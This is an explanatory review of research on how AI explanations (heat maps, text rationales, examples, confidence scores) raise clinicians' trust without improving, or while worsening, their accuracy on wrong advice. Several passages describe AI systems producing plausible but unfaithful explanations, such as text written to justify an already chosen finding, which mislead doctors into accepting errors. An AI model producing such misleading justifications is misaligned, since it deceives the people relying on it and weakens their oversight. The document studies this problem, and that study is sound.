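# The trust–accuracy gap in clinicians' use of AI explanations

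## AI advice, explanations and trust: the background

Clinical decision support systems are programs that advise doctors, nurses and other clinicians about individual patients. Many AI-based systems also display an explanation, which can be anything that shows why the system gave the advice or what the advice is based on. Developers add explanations partly so that clinicians will trust the system, and partly so that they will notice when it is wrong. A trust–accuracy gap exists when an explanation raises clinicians' trust but their decisions don't improve, or get worse. "Worse" here usually means worse in cases where the AI is wrong, not necessarily worse overall.

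A junior doctor might have to decide from a chest X-ray whether a patient with a cough and a fever has pneumonia. AI software suggests pneumonia, marks the lower part of the right lung with a coloured patch, and adds a line of text describing a shadow there that fits an infection. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave 85 doctors and medical students a similar task. Participants caught fewer of the AI's errors with a text explanation alone than with a coloured overlay alone.

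The advice is either right or wrong, and the doctor either follows it or rejects it, which makes four outcomes.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance: the doctor misses a pneumonia that the AI found |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance: the doctor treats a pneumonia that is not there | Correct decision: the doctor catches the error |

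Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that these categories reflect only the doctor's final decision. When the AI correctly identifies pneumonia, a doctor who had already spotted it is classified the same way as one who would have missed it without the AI.

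### What an explanation can show

The coloured patch is a heat map, which marks the regions of the image that most influenced the AI's output. Heat maps are the most common kind of explanation in medical imaging, and a method called Grad-CAM produces many of them. A heat map can show that a system responded to the wrong place, such as a pacemaker or the lettering at the edge of the film, but it doesn't show what the system found there. Even when the patch covers the right part of the lung, the doctor cannot tell from it whether the system has distinguished pneumonia from collapsed tissue in the same spot.

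A text explanation can supply some of that by naming the sign, its position and its severity, each of which the doctor can check against the film. But in the software that Kayser and colleagues built, a language component wrote the reason after the classifier had picked a finding, and used that finding as one of its inputs. Wrong findings therefore also came with reasons in their favour.

Example-based explanations show similar or typical past cases alongside the new one. If the past cases look unlike the patient's, the clinician has reason to doubt the AI's advice, but has to find the difference unaided. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a system of this type with ten sonographers estimating how far along a pregnancy was.

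A confidence score is the system's estimate of the probability that its output is right. It can flag a doubtful case without giving a reason, and it is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of outputs scored at 80% are right. Systems can also combine several kinds of explanation. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) first showed 28 clinicians only a label for each breast image (healthy, benign or malignant). They then added a probability for each label, then the estimated location of the tumour, and finally a location map with areas of high and low confidence.

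All of these are local explanations, because they concern one output for one patient. A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general, for instance which features weigh most across all patients. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), a review of ten studies, lists both, along with counterfactual explanations, which give the threshold at which the advice would change. The doctor with the X-ray cannot tell from a heat map of this film how often the system misses pneumonia, or from a general description of the system whether it has misread this film.

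### Plausible and faithful

An explanation can convince a doctor and still misdescribe how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gave the definitions that most later work uses. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For example, a classifier might learn that films from portable X-ray machines tend to come from sicker patients, and output "pneumonia" because a film looks like it came from a portable machine. The accompanying text might describe a shadow in the right lung. If the shadow is there and the patient has pneumonia, the explanation is plausible and true, but it is unfaithful because the shadow played no part in the classifier's answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) states more generally that a correct explanation is unfaithful if the model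 reached the same conclusion in another way.

The explanation does no harm on that film. The harm comes with the next patient, who has healthy lungs and a portable X-ray, and for whom the system may again produce a fluent reason. Jacovi and Goldberg considered a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and the supposed reasons for it, and concluded that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Heat maps also carry this risk. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026), a review, warns that persuasive but diffuse heat maps can mask a model's failures and make clinicians overconfident.

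Nobody can tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful. Researchers test faithfulness with indirect measures, each with its own assumptions, and the results vary between tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. A clinician at a workstation is in a weaker position than these researchers and can judge only whether the explanation is convincing and whether it fits the film.

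### Trust, reliance, confidence and accuracy

This literature distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. The distinction comes largely from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on people working with autopilots, plant controllers and similar machinery. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a doctor with a low opinion of the software may still follow it at the end of a night shift.

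Confidence in one's own diagnosis is also a separate measure, and it can stay the same while accuracy changes. Rosenbacke and colleagues' review describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which 223 physicians read X-rays with AI advice, some of them with explanatory annotations on the image. The annotations improved the accuracy of the internal and emergency medicine doctors, who had no specialist training in radiology, but had no meaningful effect on their confidence in their final diagnoses. Another study in the review, of 13 radiologists, used a confidence score as its marker for trust, so a finding reported as "trust" in one paper may be reported as confidence in another.

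Accuracy is whether the final decision is right. Researchers can compute it over all cases, or separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Trust questionnaires can't substitute for either measure. Raees and Papangelis observe that people may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them, in which case the rating doesn't show whether they can tell its good advice from its bad.

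### Trust that matches the system

Lee and See began with cases of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty navigation system alone for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See concluded that designers should aim for trust that matches what the system can do. They graphed the person's trust against the system's capability. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal. Overtrust, above the diagonal, leads people to use the system where they should not, and distrust, below it, leads them to neglect a system that would help. A rise in trust is therefore an improvement only for someone who started below the diagonal.

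Calibration in this sense describes only the general level of trust. If X-ray software is right 70% of the time and the doctor knows it, the doctor's trust is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor still doesn't know which films the software misreads. Lee and See used two other terms for what calibration leaves out. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust tracks particular functions and moments, for example whether it reflects that a system does well on pneumonia but badly on the kind of film at hand.

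Explanations seemed to offer a basis for trusting AI advice. Lee and See listed a machine's track record, its designers' purpose and its process, meaning how it works, among the things that people base trust on. An explanation gives information about the process in each case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method called LIME for producing such explanations. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, for instance with some of the symptoms removed, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, giving most influence to the copies closest to the original, and the weights serve as the explanation. In the paper's example, a model labels a patient as having flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the label and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor who knows flu can use this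 list to decide whether to accept the advice, since a bad reason should be a sign of bad advice.

They also showed explanations working in a setting far from medicine. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its outputs, two of them wrong. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world. After they saw which parts of each picture had driven the output, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Trust fell to about the level the classifier deserved. But the students had training in machine learning, the same people answered twice with no comparison group, and the planted flaw was obvious once the explanation showed it. They were also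 judging a classifier as a whole, whereas a doctor has to judge one piece of advice about one patient.

American regulators have adopted a similar expectation. The FDA's guidance of 29 January, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out which advisory programs are not regulated as medical devices. One of the four conditions is that clinicians should be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The guidance links this condition to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, whatever explanation it displays, so the program in the X-ray scene remains a regulated device.

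A bad explanation can expose bad advice only when the two occur together, and they don't always. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was clinically correct, and sorted the pairings of advice and explanation into four types. A poor explanation with wrong advice is "revealing", which is the case Ribeiro and colleagues had in mind. A good explanation with wrong advice is "misleading". For example, the text may describe a shadow that is on the film but has some other cause. When the advice is right, a good explanation is "convincing" and a poor one is "confusing", since it gives the doctor a reason to reject a correct answer. Even a revealing explanation exposes wrong advice only if the doctor looks at it and recognises what is wrong.

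### Three forms of the gap

The trust–accuracy gap can take three forms, and an invented example shows how they differ. Doctors read 100 X-rays and answer yes or no to the finding the AI suggests for each. The AI is right on 70 and wrong on 30. In every row after the first, an explanation has raised the doctors' trust.

| | Right advice followed (of 70) | Wrong advice rejected (of 30) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
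|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 18 | 74 |
| Accuracy stays flat | 56 | 18 | 74 |
| Accuracy falls only where the AI is wrong | 62 | 12 | 74 |
| Overall accuracy falls | 58 | 8 | 66 |

When accuracy stays the same on both right and wrong advice, the explanation has changed only how doctors feel about the system. When accuracy falls only where the AI is wrong, doctors have become more willing to agree with its advice in general. If they gain six correct decisions on right advice and lose six on wrong advice, their overall accuracy stays the same. It falls when the losses exceed the gains.

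The share of wrong advice can determine which form a study finds. If the doctors who gained six and lost six used an AI that is right 90 times in 100, and responded to right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, they would make about 84 correct decisions with the explanation, against 78 without it. The explanation would look like an improvement, even though they would still miss a third of the errors they used to catch.

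Each form therefore needs its own evidence. A study can show that accuracy stayed flat only if it is large enough to rule out a difference that would matter to patients. To detect a fall in accuracy that occurs only when the AI's advice is wrong, researchers must include enough wrong advice and report those cases separately. Rezaeian and colleagues showed ten images in each condition, with a system whose diagnostic accuracy was 81%, so a clinician would see only about two errors per condition, which is very little evidence. A claim about overall accuracy in practice depends on a realistic share of errors, but experimenters often raise that share on purpose. Kayser and colleagues set their AI to be right 70% of the time so that participants would see enough correct and incorrect advice. An overall result at that setting may not apply to a hospital whose system makes fewer errors.

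## Measuring trust and accuracy separately

To find a trust–accuracy gap, researchers have to measure what clinicians think of a system and, separately, how often their decisions are right. They should also record what clinicians do with the advice, because a fall in accuracy is hard to explain without knowing whether they followed the AI more or less. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown et al., 2025) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of these, 33 measured performance, 20 attitudes and 18 actions, but only five measured all three.

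### Ratings and rankings of trust

Most researchers measure trust by asking people how far they agree with statements about it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four statements with seven-point scales. The answers were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of this, was 0.89), but that doesn't show that the statements were suitable for measuring trust. One statement was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind", which would be hard to apply to X-ray software. People also use scales differently, so a 4 from one radiologist may express as much trust as a 5 from another.

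Rankings avoid part of that problem by having the same person use two systems and then name the one they trust more or would rather work with. A ranking doesn't show how large the difference is, or whether the person's trust in the preferred system is justified, since they may trust both systems too much.

Researchers can also ask clinicians to estimate how often the AI is right, which is called perceived accuracy. Unlike a trust rating, this estimate can be compared with a true value. A doctor who puts the software at 95% when it is right 80% of the time is overtrusting it. But the estimate is about the system in general, not its reading of a particular film.

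Clinical studies also use various substitutes for trust. Of the 20 studies of attitudes that Jackson and colleagues found, 11 measured trust itself. Others measured confidence, the perceived usefulness or quality of the system, or how well clinicians felt they understood it.

None of these answers predicts behaviour well. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people with higher scores on a trust scale followed the AI's advice more often, but the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in following it (a correlation of 0.425) and about 7% of the variation in how often people used the AI's explanations. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to give lower trust scores, so a low score may come from someone who is checking the AI's advice.

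### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the advice, but it only loosely limits how accurate those decisions can be. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right on two-thirds of yes-or-no cases and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. The person's decisions are all correct if they reject only wrong advice, but just one-third are correct if they reject only right advice.

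Agreement also includes cases in which the doctor had already reached the AI's answer independently. Suppose two doctors each end up agreeing with the AI on 80 of 100 films. Before seeing the AI's answers, the first had reached the same reading on 78 films, and she then changed her mind on 2. The second had reached the same reading on 60 and changed his mind on 20. The switching rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the doctor moves to the AI's answer, is 2 of 22 for the first doctor and 20 of 40 for the second. It doesn't show whether they were right to switch.

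For quantities such as a drug dose, researchers use weight of advice, which is how far the person moved divided by how far the advice would have taken them:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a doctor first chooses 40 mg, sees a recommendation of 60 mg and settles on 50 mg, the weight of advice is 0.5 because the doctor moved halfway toward the recommendation. It would still be 0.5 if 60 mg were an overdose, so it doesn't measure accuracy. It is undefined when the recommendation matches the doctor's first choice.

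Switching and weight of advice both require a first decision without the AI. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected one. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that this design doesn't resemble the many workplaces that show the advice and the case together, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. Without the first decision, however, researchers can't tell whether the AI persuaded someone or that person would have given the same answer anyway.

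### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

None of these measures of reliance accounts for whether the advice was right. Under a common definition, reliance is appropriate when people agree with right advice and disagree with wrong advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) quotes this definition but notes that the field has not settled on one. Measuring appropriate reliance under this definition requires both the share of right advice that people follow and the share of wrong advice that they reject. Only 13 of the 45 clinical studies in Jackson and colleagues' review split their results by whether the advice was right.

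Splitting final decisions this way still groups doctors misled by the AI with those who would have made the same mistake anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only cases where the first decision differs from the AI's advice. The table compares the two scoring methods, leaving out the two unusual combinations in which a doctor abandons an answer that matches the AI's advice.

| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Score from the final decision | Score from the change of mind |
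|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | No score |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No score |

Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the right answer when their first decision was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first decision when it was right and the AI's advice was wrong. Both are proportions, so someone who always chose correctly between their own decision and the AI's advice would score 1 on each.

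The ratios exclude the case in the last row of the table. If a doctor and the AI both overlook a pneumonia, the patient goes home untreated and neither ratio changes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when the first decision and the advice agree, nobody can infer reliance from the final decision. That is a fair reason to exclude the case from a measure of reliance, but a hospital would still want to know that the patient went untreated. A third approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, keeps every combination and labels each as beneficial or detrimental. Only two of their 22 studies took this approach, while ten took each of the other two.

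Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 199 people who had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Half saw only the AI's answer, and half also saw the words that had influenced it most. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. With the highlighted words, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance went from 72% to 69%, a difference well within chance. Trust ratings were 4.45 without the explanation and 4.40 with it, so measuring trust alone would have missed the rise in AI reliance.

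The researchers took the result as a sign that people had not simply followed more advice overall, since that would also have lowered relative self-reliance. But the sample was too small to settle this. Relative self-reliance could have fallen by up to about ten points without their test detecting it, and a fall of that size would match the gain in relative AI reliance.

### Following too often, or on the wrong cases

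Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed the advice more. But when researchers score the same experiments case by case, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should have followed it less.

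One solution is to separate how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. The reliance level is the probability that the person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The person is then compared with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and must pick one of the two answers.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 20 films. The AI is right on 12 and the doctor on the other eight, and the films contain enough information to tell which are which. The ideal reader follows the AI only on the 12 where it is right, and so gets all 20 right. The doctor follows it on 15 films, nine where it is right and six where it is wrong, and so gets 11 right. An ideal reader who also had to follow the AI on 15 films would get 17 right. The doctor therefore loses three decisions by following the AI too often (reliance loss) and six by following it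 on the wrong films (discrimination loss).

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations had helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which arose because people couldn't tell which advice to doubt. Making them more sceptical in general would therefore have barely improved their performance.

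The method's weakness is that researchers have to estimate the ideal decision-maker's score from limited data. Guo and colleagues mainly used an estimate that overfits, which sets the ideal score too high and exaggerates the discrimination loss. However, they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

### From separate scores to overall accuracy

Accuracy on right advice and accuracy on wrong advice combine into overall accuracy as a weighted average. If p is the share of cases on which the AI is right, then

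overall accuracy = p × (accuracy on right advice) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on wrong advice)

Suppose an explanation adds g percentage points on right advice and costs l points on wrong advice. Overall accuracy changes by p × g − (1 − p) × l. That is above zero when p × g is larger than (1 − p) × l, and rearranging gives the condition

p > l / (g + l)

With a gain of 3 points and a loss of 9, the threshold is 9/12, or 75%. The table shows the formula's results for this explanation at four levels of AI accuracy.

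| AI accuracy (p) | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 4.5 | −3.0 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 2.7 | −0.6 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 0.9 | +1.8 |

The calculation holds g and l fixed while p changes, but in practice people's behavior may change g and l too. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to over-rely on a highly skilled AI and under-rely on a less skilled one. A threshold from one study is therefore a rough guide to what would happen with a better or worse system.

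When doctors choose between two answers, their overall accuracy can also rise without them getting better at judging advice. Suppose they follow 80% of the AI's right advice and 40% of its wrong advice, and an explanation makes them 5 points more likely to follow either. They now follow 85% and 45%, so the difference is still 40 points. Their accuracy rises by 5 points when the AI is right and falls by 5 points when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a fraction p of cases, overall accuracy changes by 5 × (2p − 1) points, which is a gain whenever the AI is right more than half the time. At p = 70%, accuracy rises from 74% to 76%.

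*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that if explanations work by inducing blind trust, it is naive to think that the person is providing meaningful oversight.

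Equal accuracy can also hide differences in how often doctors follow the AI. If an AI is right on 70 of 100 films, a doctor who always follows it scores 70. A doctor who overrides it on 30 films, correcting 15 of its 30 errors but rejecting 15 right answers, also scores 70. Schoeffer and colleagues argue that two explanations or other aids can likewise look equally effective when one leads people to override the AI more and the other leads them to override it less.

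The arithmetic above counts every error as equal, but missing a pneumonia is usually worse than giving antibiotics to someone who didn't need them. Guo and colleagues score decisions by their payoff, so a mistake can count in proportion to the harm it does. If the average error that an explanation adds on wrong advice does k times as much harm as the average error it prevents on right advice, the condition for the threshold becomes p > k × l / (g + k × l). With g = 3, l = 9 and k = 3, the threshold rises from 75% to 90%. It would fall if k were below 1. The value of k depends on which mistakes the AI makes, because a wrong "healthy" and a wrong "pneumonia" put patients at risk in different ways.

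### An early demonstration with plates of food

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) measured both trust and accuracy, and found that trust was higher with one kind of explanation and accuracy with another. Their participants were lay people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who judged from 24 photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a given percentage of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time also gave an answer.

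After exclusions, the analysis covered 102 people. Eighteen worked without the AI, 19 saw its answers alone, and 65 saw its answers with explanations. Those 65 saw one kind of explanation for half of the photographs and a second kind for the other half, in varying order. The rule-like explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised that did or did not bring the plate above the threshold. The example-based explanation showed four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar. Either kind could expose an error. The list might include bacon when there was none on the plate, or the four photographs might show sweet potato fries when the meal was churros.

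People trusted the AI more when it gave explanations, rating it 3.56 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.17 without explanations. They also made more correct decisions overall: 74% with explanations, 68% with the AI alone, and 46% without any AI. Trust and accuracy rose together on these measures, so the explanations would have looked like a success if nothing else had been measured.

The comparison between the two kinds of explanation came out differently.

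| | Rule-like | Example-based |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Accuracy on right advice | 81% | 78% |
| Accuracy on wrong advice | 48% | 63% |

When Buçinca and colleagues asked people to choose between the two AIs, 65% trusted the rule-like AI more, 68% found it more helpful and 63% preferred it. Yet when the AI's advice was wrong, people did worse with the rule-like explanations than with the other kind, getting fewer than half of the cases right. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds when the advice was right, or overall.

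Taken at face value, switching from example-based to rule-like explanations raised accuracy by 3 points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 15 points when the advice was wrong. At those rates, rule-like explanations improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than 83% of the time (15/18). In the experiment the AI was right 75% of the time, which puts rule-like explanations 1.5 points behind. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would be 1.2 points ahead. These estimates are rough because the 3-point gain may not be real.

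Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, although the researchers got the same main results in an almost identical repeat of the experiment. They reported accuracy separately for right and wrong advice only for the two kinds of explanation, so the experiment shows that one kind left people worse at catching errors than the other, but not that either left them worse than no explanation would have. The participants were also crowdworkers estimating the fat in food, without a clinician's knowledge or responsibility.

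Which explanation people preferred depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and had to predict what the AI would decide, a common shortcut for testing whether an explanation helps people understand a system. This time they trusted the example-based version more (3.55 against 3.40), and 62% said they would rather use it. They predicted the AI's decisions correctly 64% of the time with either version. A developer who relied on this test would have chosen a different explanation than one who asked people after they had made real decisions.

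The researchers then asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the original judging task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the example-based explanations and nine said they trusted them more, again the reverse of the main experiment. Many said the examples made errors easier to spot, but participants also agreed with wrong advice more often when it came with examples. The sample is too small to establish much. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking through each decision made participants think harder about the explanations, just as predicting the AI's decisions had. If so, usability sessions in which doctors narrate what they are doing could mislead researchers about what the doctors will trust on an ordinary shift.

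### When the AI is much more accurate

The simulated AI in the food experiment was wrong a quarter of the time. Some current systems are far more accurate than the people they would advise. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), published in October, compared a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated patients. Both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The comparison on the hard cases somewhat favors the AI. As Сизов (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, such patients usually go to specialists or teams, and the physicians in the study were generalists working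 alone.

The comparison gives a value for p but not for g or l, because the physicians worked without the AI's advice. The explanation that gained 3 points on right advice and lost 9 on wrong advice lowered overall accuracy when p was 70%. With p at 83%, it would raise overall accuracy by about 1 point, because clinicians would have fewer AI errors to defer to.

It also becomes harder for a physician to improve on the AI's accuracy. Out of 100 hard cases, the AI gets 83 right and 17 wrong. A physician who rejects ten of the right answers has to correct more than ten of the wrong ones to do better than accepting every answer. When the diagnosis is open-ended, that means finding the right diagnosis as well as noticing that the AI is wrong. Guo and colleagues found a similar limit when they reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants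 that even an ideal combination of the two barely improved on the AI alone.

The errors that remain in a more accurate system may also be harder to catch. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people can pick out wrong advice only when the errors have some pattern. Without one, the best policy is to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average. A better system may no longer make the crude mistakes that any doctor would notice, but still make mistakes on cases that physicians also get wrong. The 83% accuracy figure doesn't show whether this is so, and some of the 17 errors might look absurd to a clinician. But if physicians would have caught only two of the 17 without an explanation, even the worst explanation could make them miss only those two. The measured loss on wrong advice would be small, because physicians would have missed the other 15 errors anyway.

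## Text explanations that persuade whether or not they are right

A text explanation gives a doctor more to check than a heat map, but it may also make the doctor more likely to agree with the advice, whether or not the advice is right. The clearest clinical evidence for this is Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. Experiments with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have had more mixed results, and in one, text helped people correct the AI's errors.

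### How a text could raise agreement

Suppose the X-ray software wrongly suggests pneumonia and adds that there is a patchy shadow low in the right lung, consistent with infection. The explanation is easy to follow because it reads like the reports the doctor sees every day, and the doctor takes this as a sign that the software has read the X-ray well. It also directs the doctor's attention to the lower right lung, where there may be a faint shadow, and away from the features that count against pneumonia, so the doctor agrees. None of this depends on the patient having pneumonia, so such an explanation would make the doctor more likely to agree whether the software was right or wrong.

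Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) suggest in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that people see familiar problem-solving phrases, infer that the model is reasoning, and conclude that its answer must be correct. They call this speculation, and their experiment did not test these steps one by one. Researchers have tested the outcome of this process more than its steps.

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a conceptual paper without new data, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that text resembling reasoning makes software look like something that can think, but that people defer to it only if they also believe it knows more than they do. Once they believe that, its answer can replace their own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which some participants, shown an explanation that contradicted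 known medical facts, did not take the contradiction as a warning and responded that "the model must know something I don't".

Even before LLMs, researchers suspected that an explanation could win trust without informing anyone. In 2019 Eiband and colleagues tested "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but contain no information, in a program that recommended meals. People reported about as much trust with these as with real explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How Do I Fool You?* (2020) showed that an explanation can also mislead by what it leaves out. People with a background in law trusted a bail model more when its explanation omitted the model's use of race and gender. Both experiments measured trust, so they don't show whether the explanations led to worse decisions.

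### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues measured both trust and decisions. Their 85 participants ranged from medical students to radiology residents, mostly in Britain and Romania. Each read 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's advice alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with text, and 20 with both text and a heat map. Each X-ray came with some information about the patient and one suggested finding, such as pneumonia or fluid overload, which participants rated as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The best-performing fifth earned double pay, an incentive to answer carefully.

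One classifier supplied all the advice and was right on 70% of the films in every condition, but participants believed they were working with four different AI systems. Any difference in how good the four "systems" seemed therefore came from the explanations. Participants ranked the systems after the last film.

| | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
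| Text and heat map | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
| Advice alone | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| Heat map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

Text had the best average rank, although slightly more people put the combination first. Participants judged the heat-map system to be 17% less accurate on average than the text system. But the three radiologists who had rated the explanations for clinical correctness beforehand generally gave the heat maps higher marks than the texts. The two sets of marks are not strictly comparable, because a text contains more specific claims, which give it more chances to be wrong.

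When the advice was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map together, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. The second difference amounts to one more missed error for every 16 pieces of wrong advice. Over all films, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

A general increase in people's willingness to agree with the AI when it gave a text could explain these results. Participants agreed with the AI on 67.3% of films when it gave a text and on an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. A loss of 6.2 points on the 30% of films with wrong advice lowers overall accuracy by about 1.9 points, which a gain of 2.7 points on the other 70% would offset. In this form of the trust–accuracy gap, people do worse only where the AI is wrong.

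The drops of 7.3 and 6.2 points show that people were worse at catching errors with text than with a heat map, but not that they were worse than they would have been with no explanation. The main evidence for that second comparison comes from the films on which the text was clinically sound and the advice was wrong.

### Sound reasons for wrong advice

An explanation can correctly identify findings on the film even when the diagnosis it supports is wrong. When the radiologists thought the AI's advice was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation identified findings that would be relevant to that advice. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the lung's air sacs), but its explanations received high ratings. A doctor who checks such an explanation against the film may find what it describes and take that as confirmation of the wrong diagnosis.

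Kayser and colleagues formed four pairings of advice and explanation by splitting each kind of explanation at the middle of its ratings. Text had its largest effect in the misleading pairings, where a good explanation accompanied wrong advice. In these cases, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the advice when they saw a text explanation than when they saw none.

In the confusing pairings, where the advice was right but the explanation was poor, participants were most accurate with text. Their accuracy was 6.6 points higher than with heat maps and 5.7 points higher than with the combination. Participants often rejected correct advice when it came with a poor heat map, but were more likely to accept it when it came with a poor text explanation. The same tendency to accept advice explained in text lowered their accuracy when the advice was wrong.

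The quality of an explanation therefore affected decisions less when the explanation was a text. On the misleading and confusing pairings taken together, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with heat maps than with no explanation, so participants were responding to what the maps showed, even when the maps misled them. On the revealing and convincing pairings, where the quality of the explanation reliably indicates whether the advice is correct, accuracy with text and heat maps combined was 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with heat maps alone. Text alone did not improve accuracy on these films over advice with no explanation, although a reader who judged the text well would have gained most on them.

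Making the texts more accurate would not solve the problem. In the experiment, better explanations raised clinicians' accuracy when the advice was right and lowered it when the advice was wrong. If a system described real shadows more precisely but still drew the wrong conclusion from them, its error would be harder to catch.

### How far the X-ray result reaches

The researchers chose doctors who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, because they stand to gain most from the software and are likely to engage with its advice. A radiologist who can read the X-ray without help may need the text less and be better able to tell when it is wrong.

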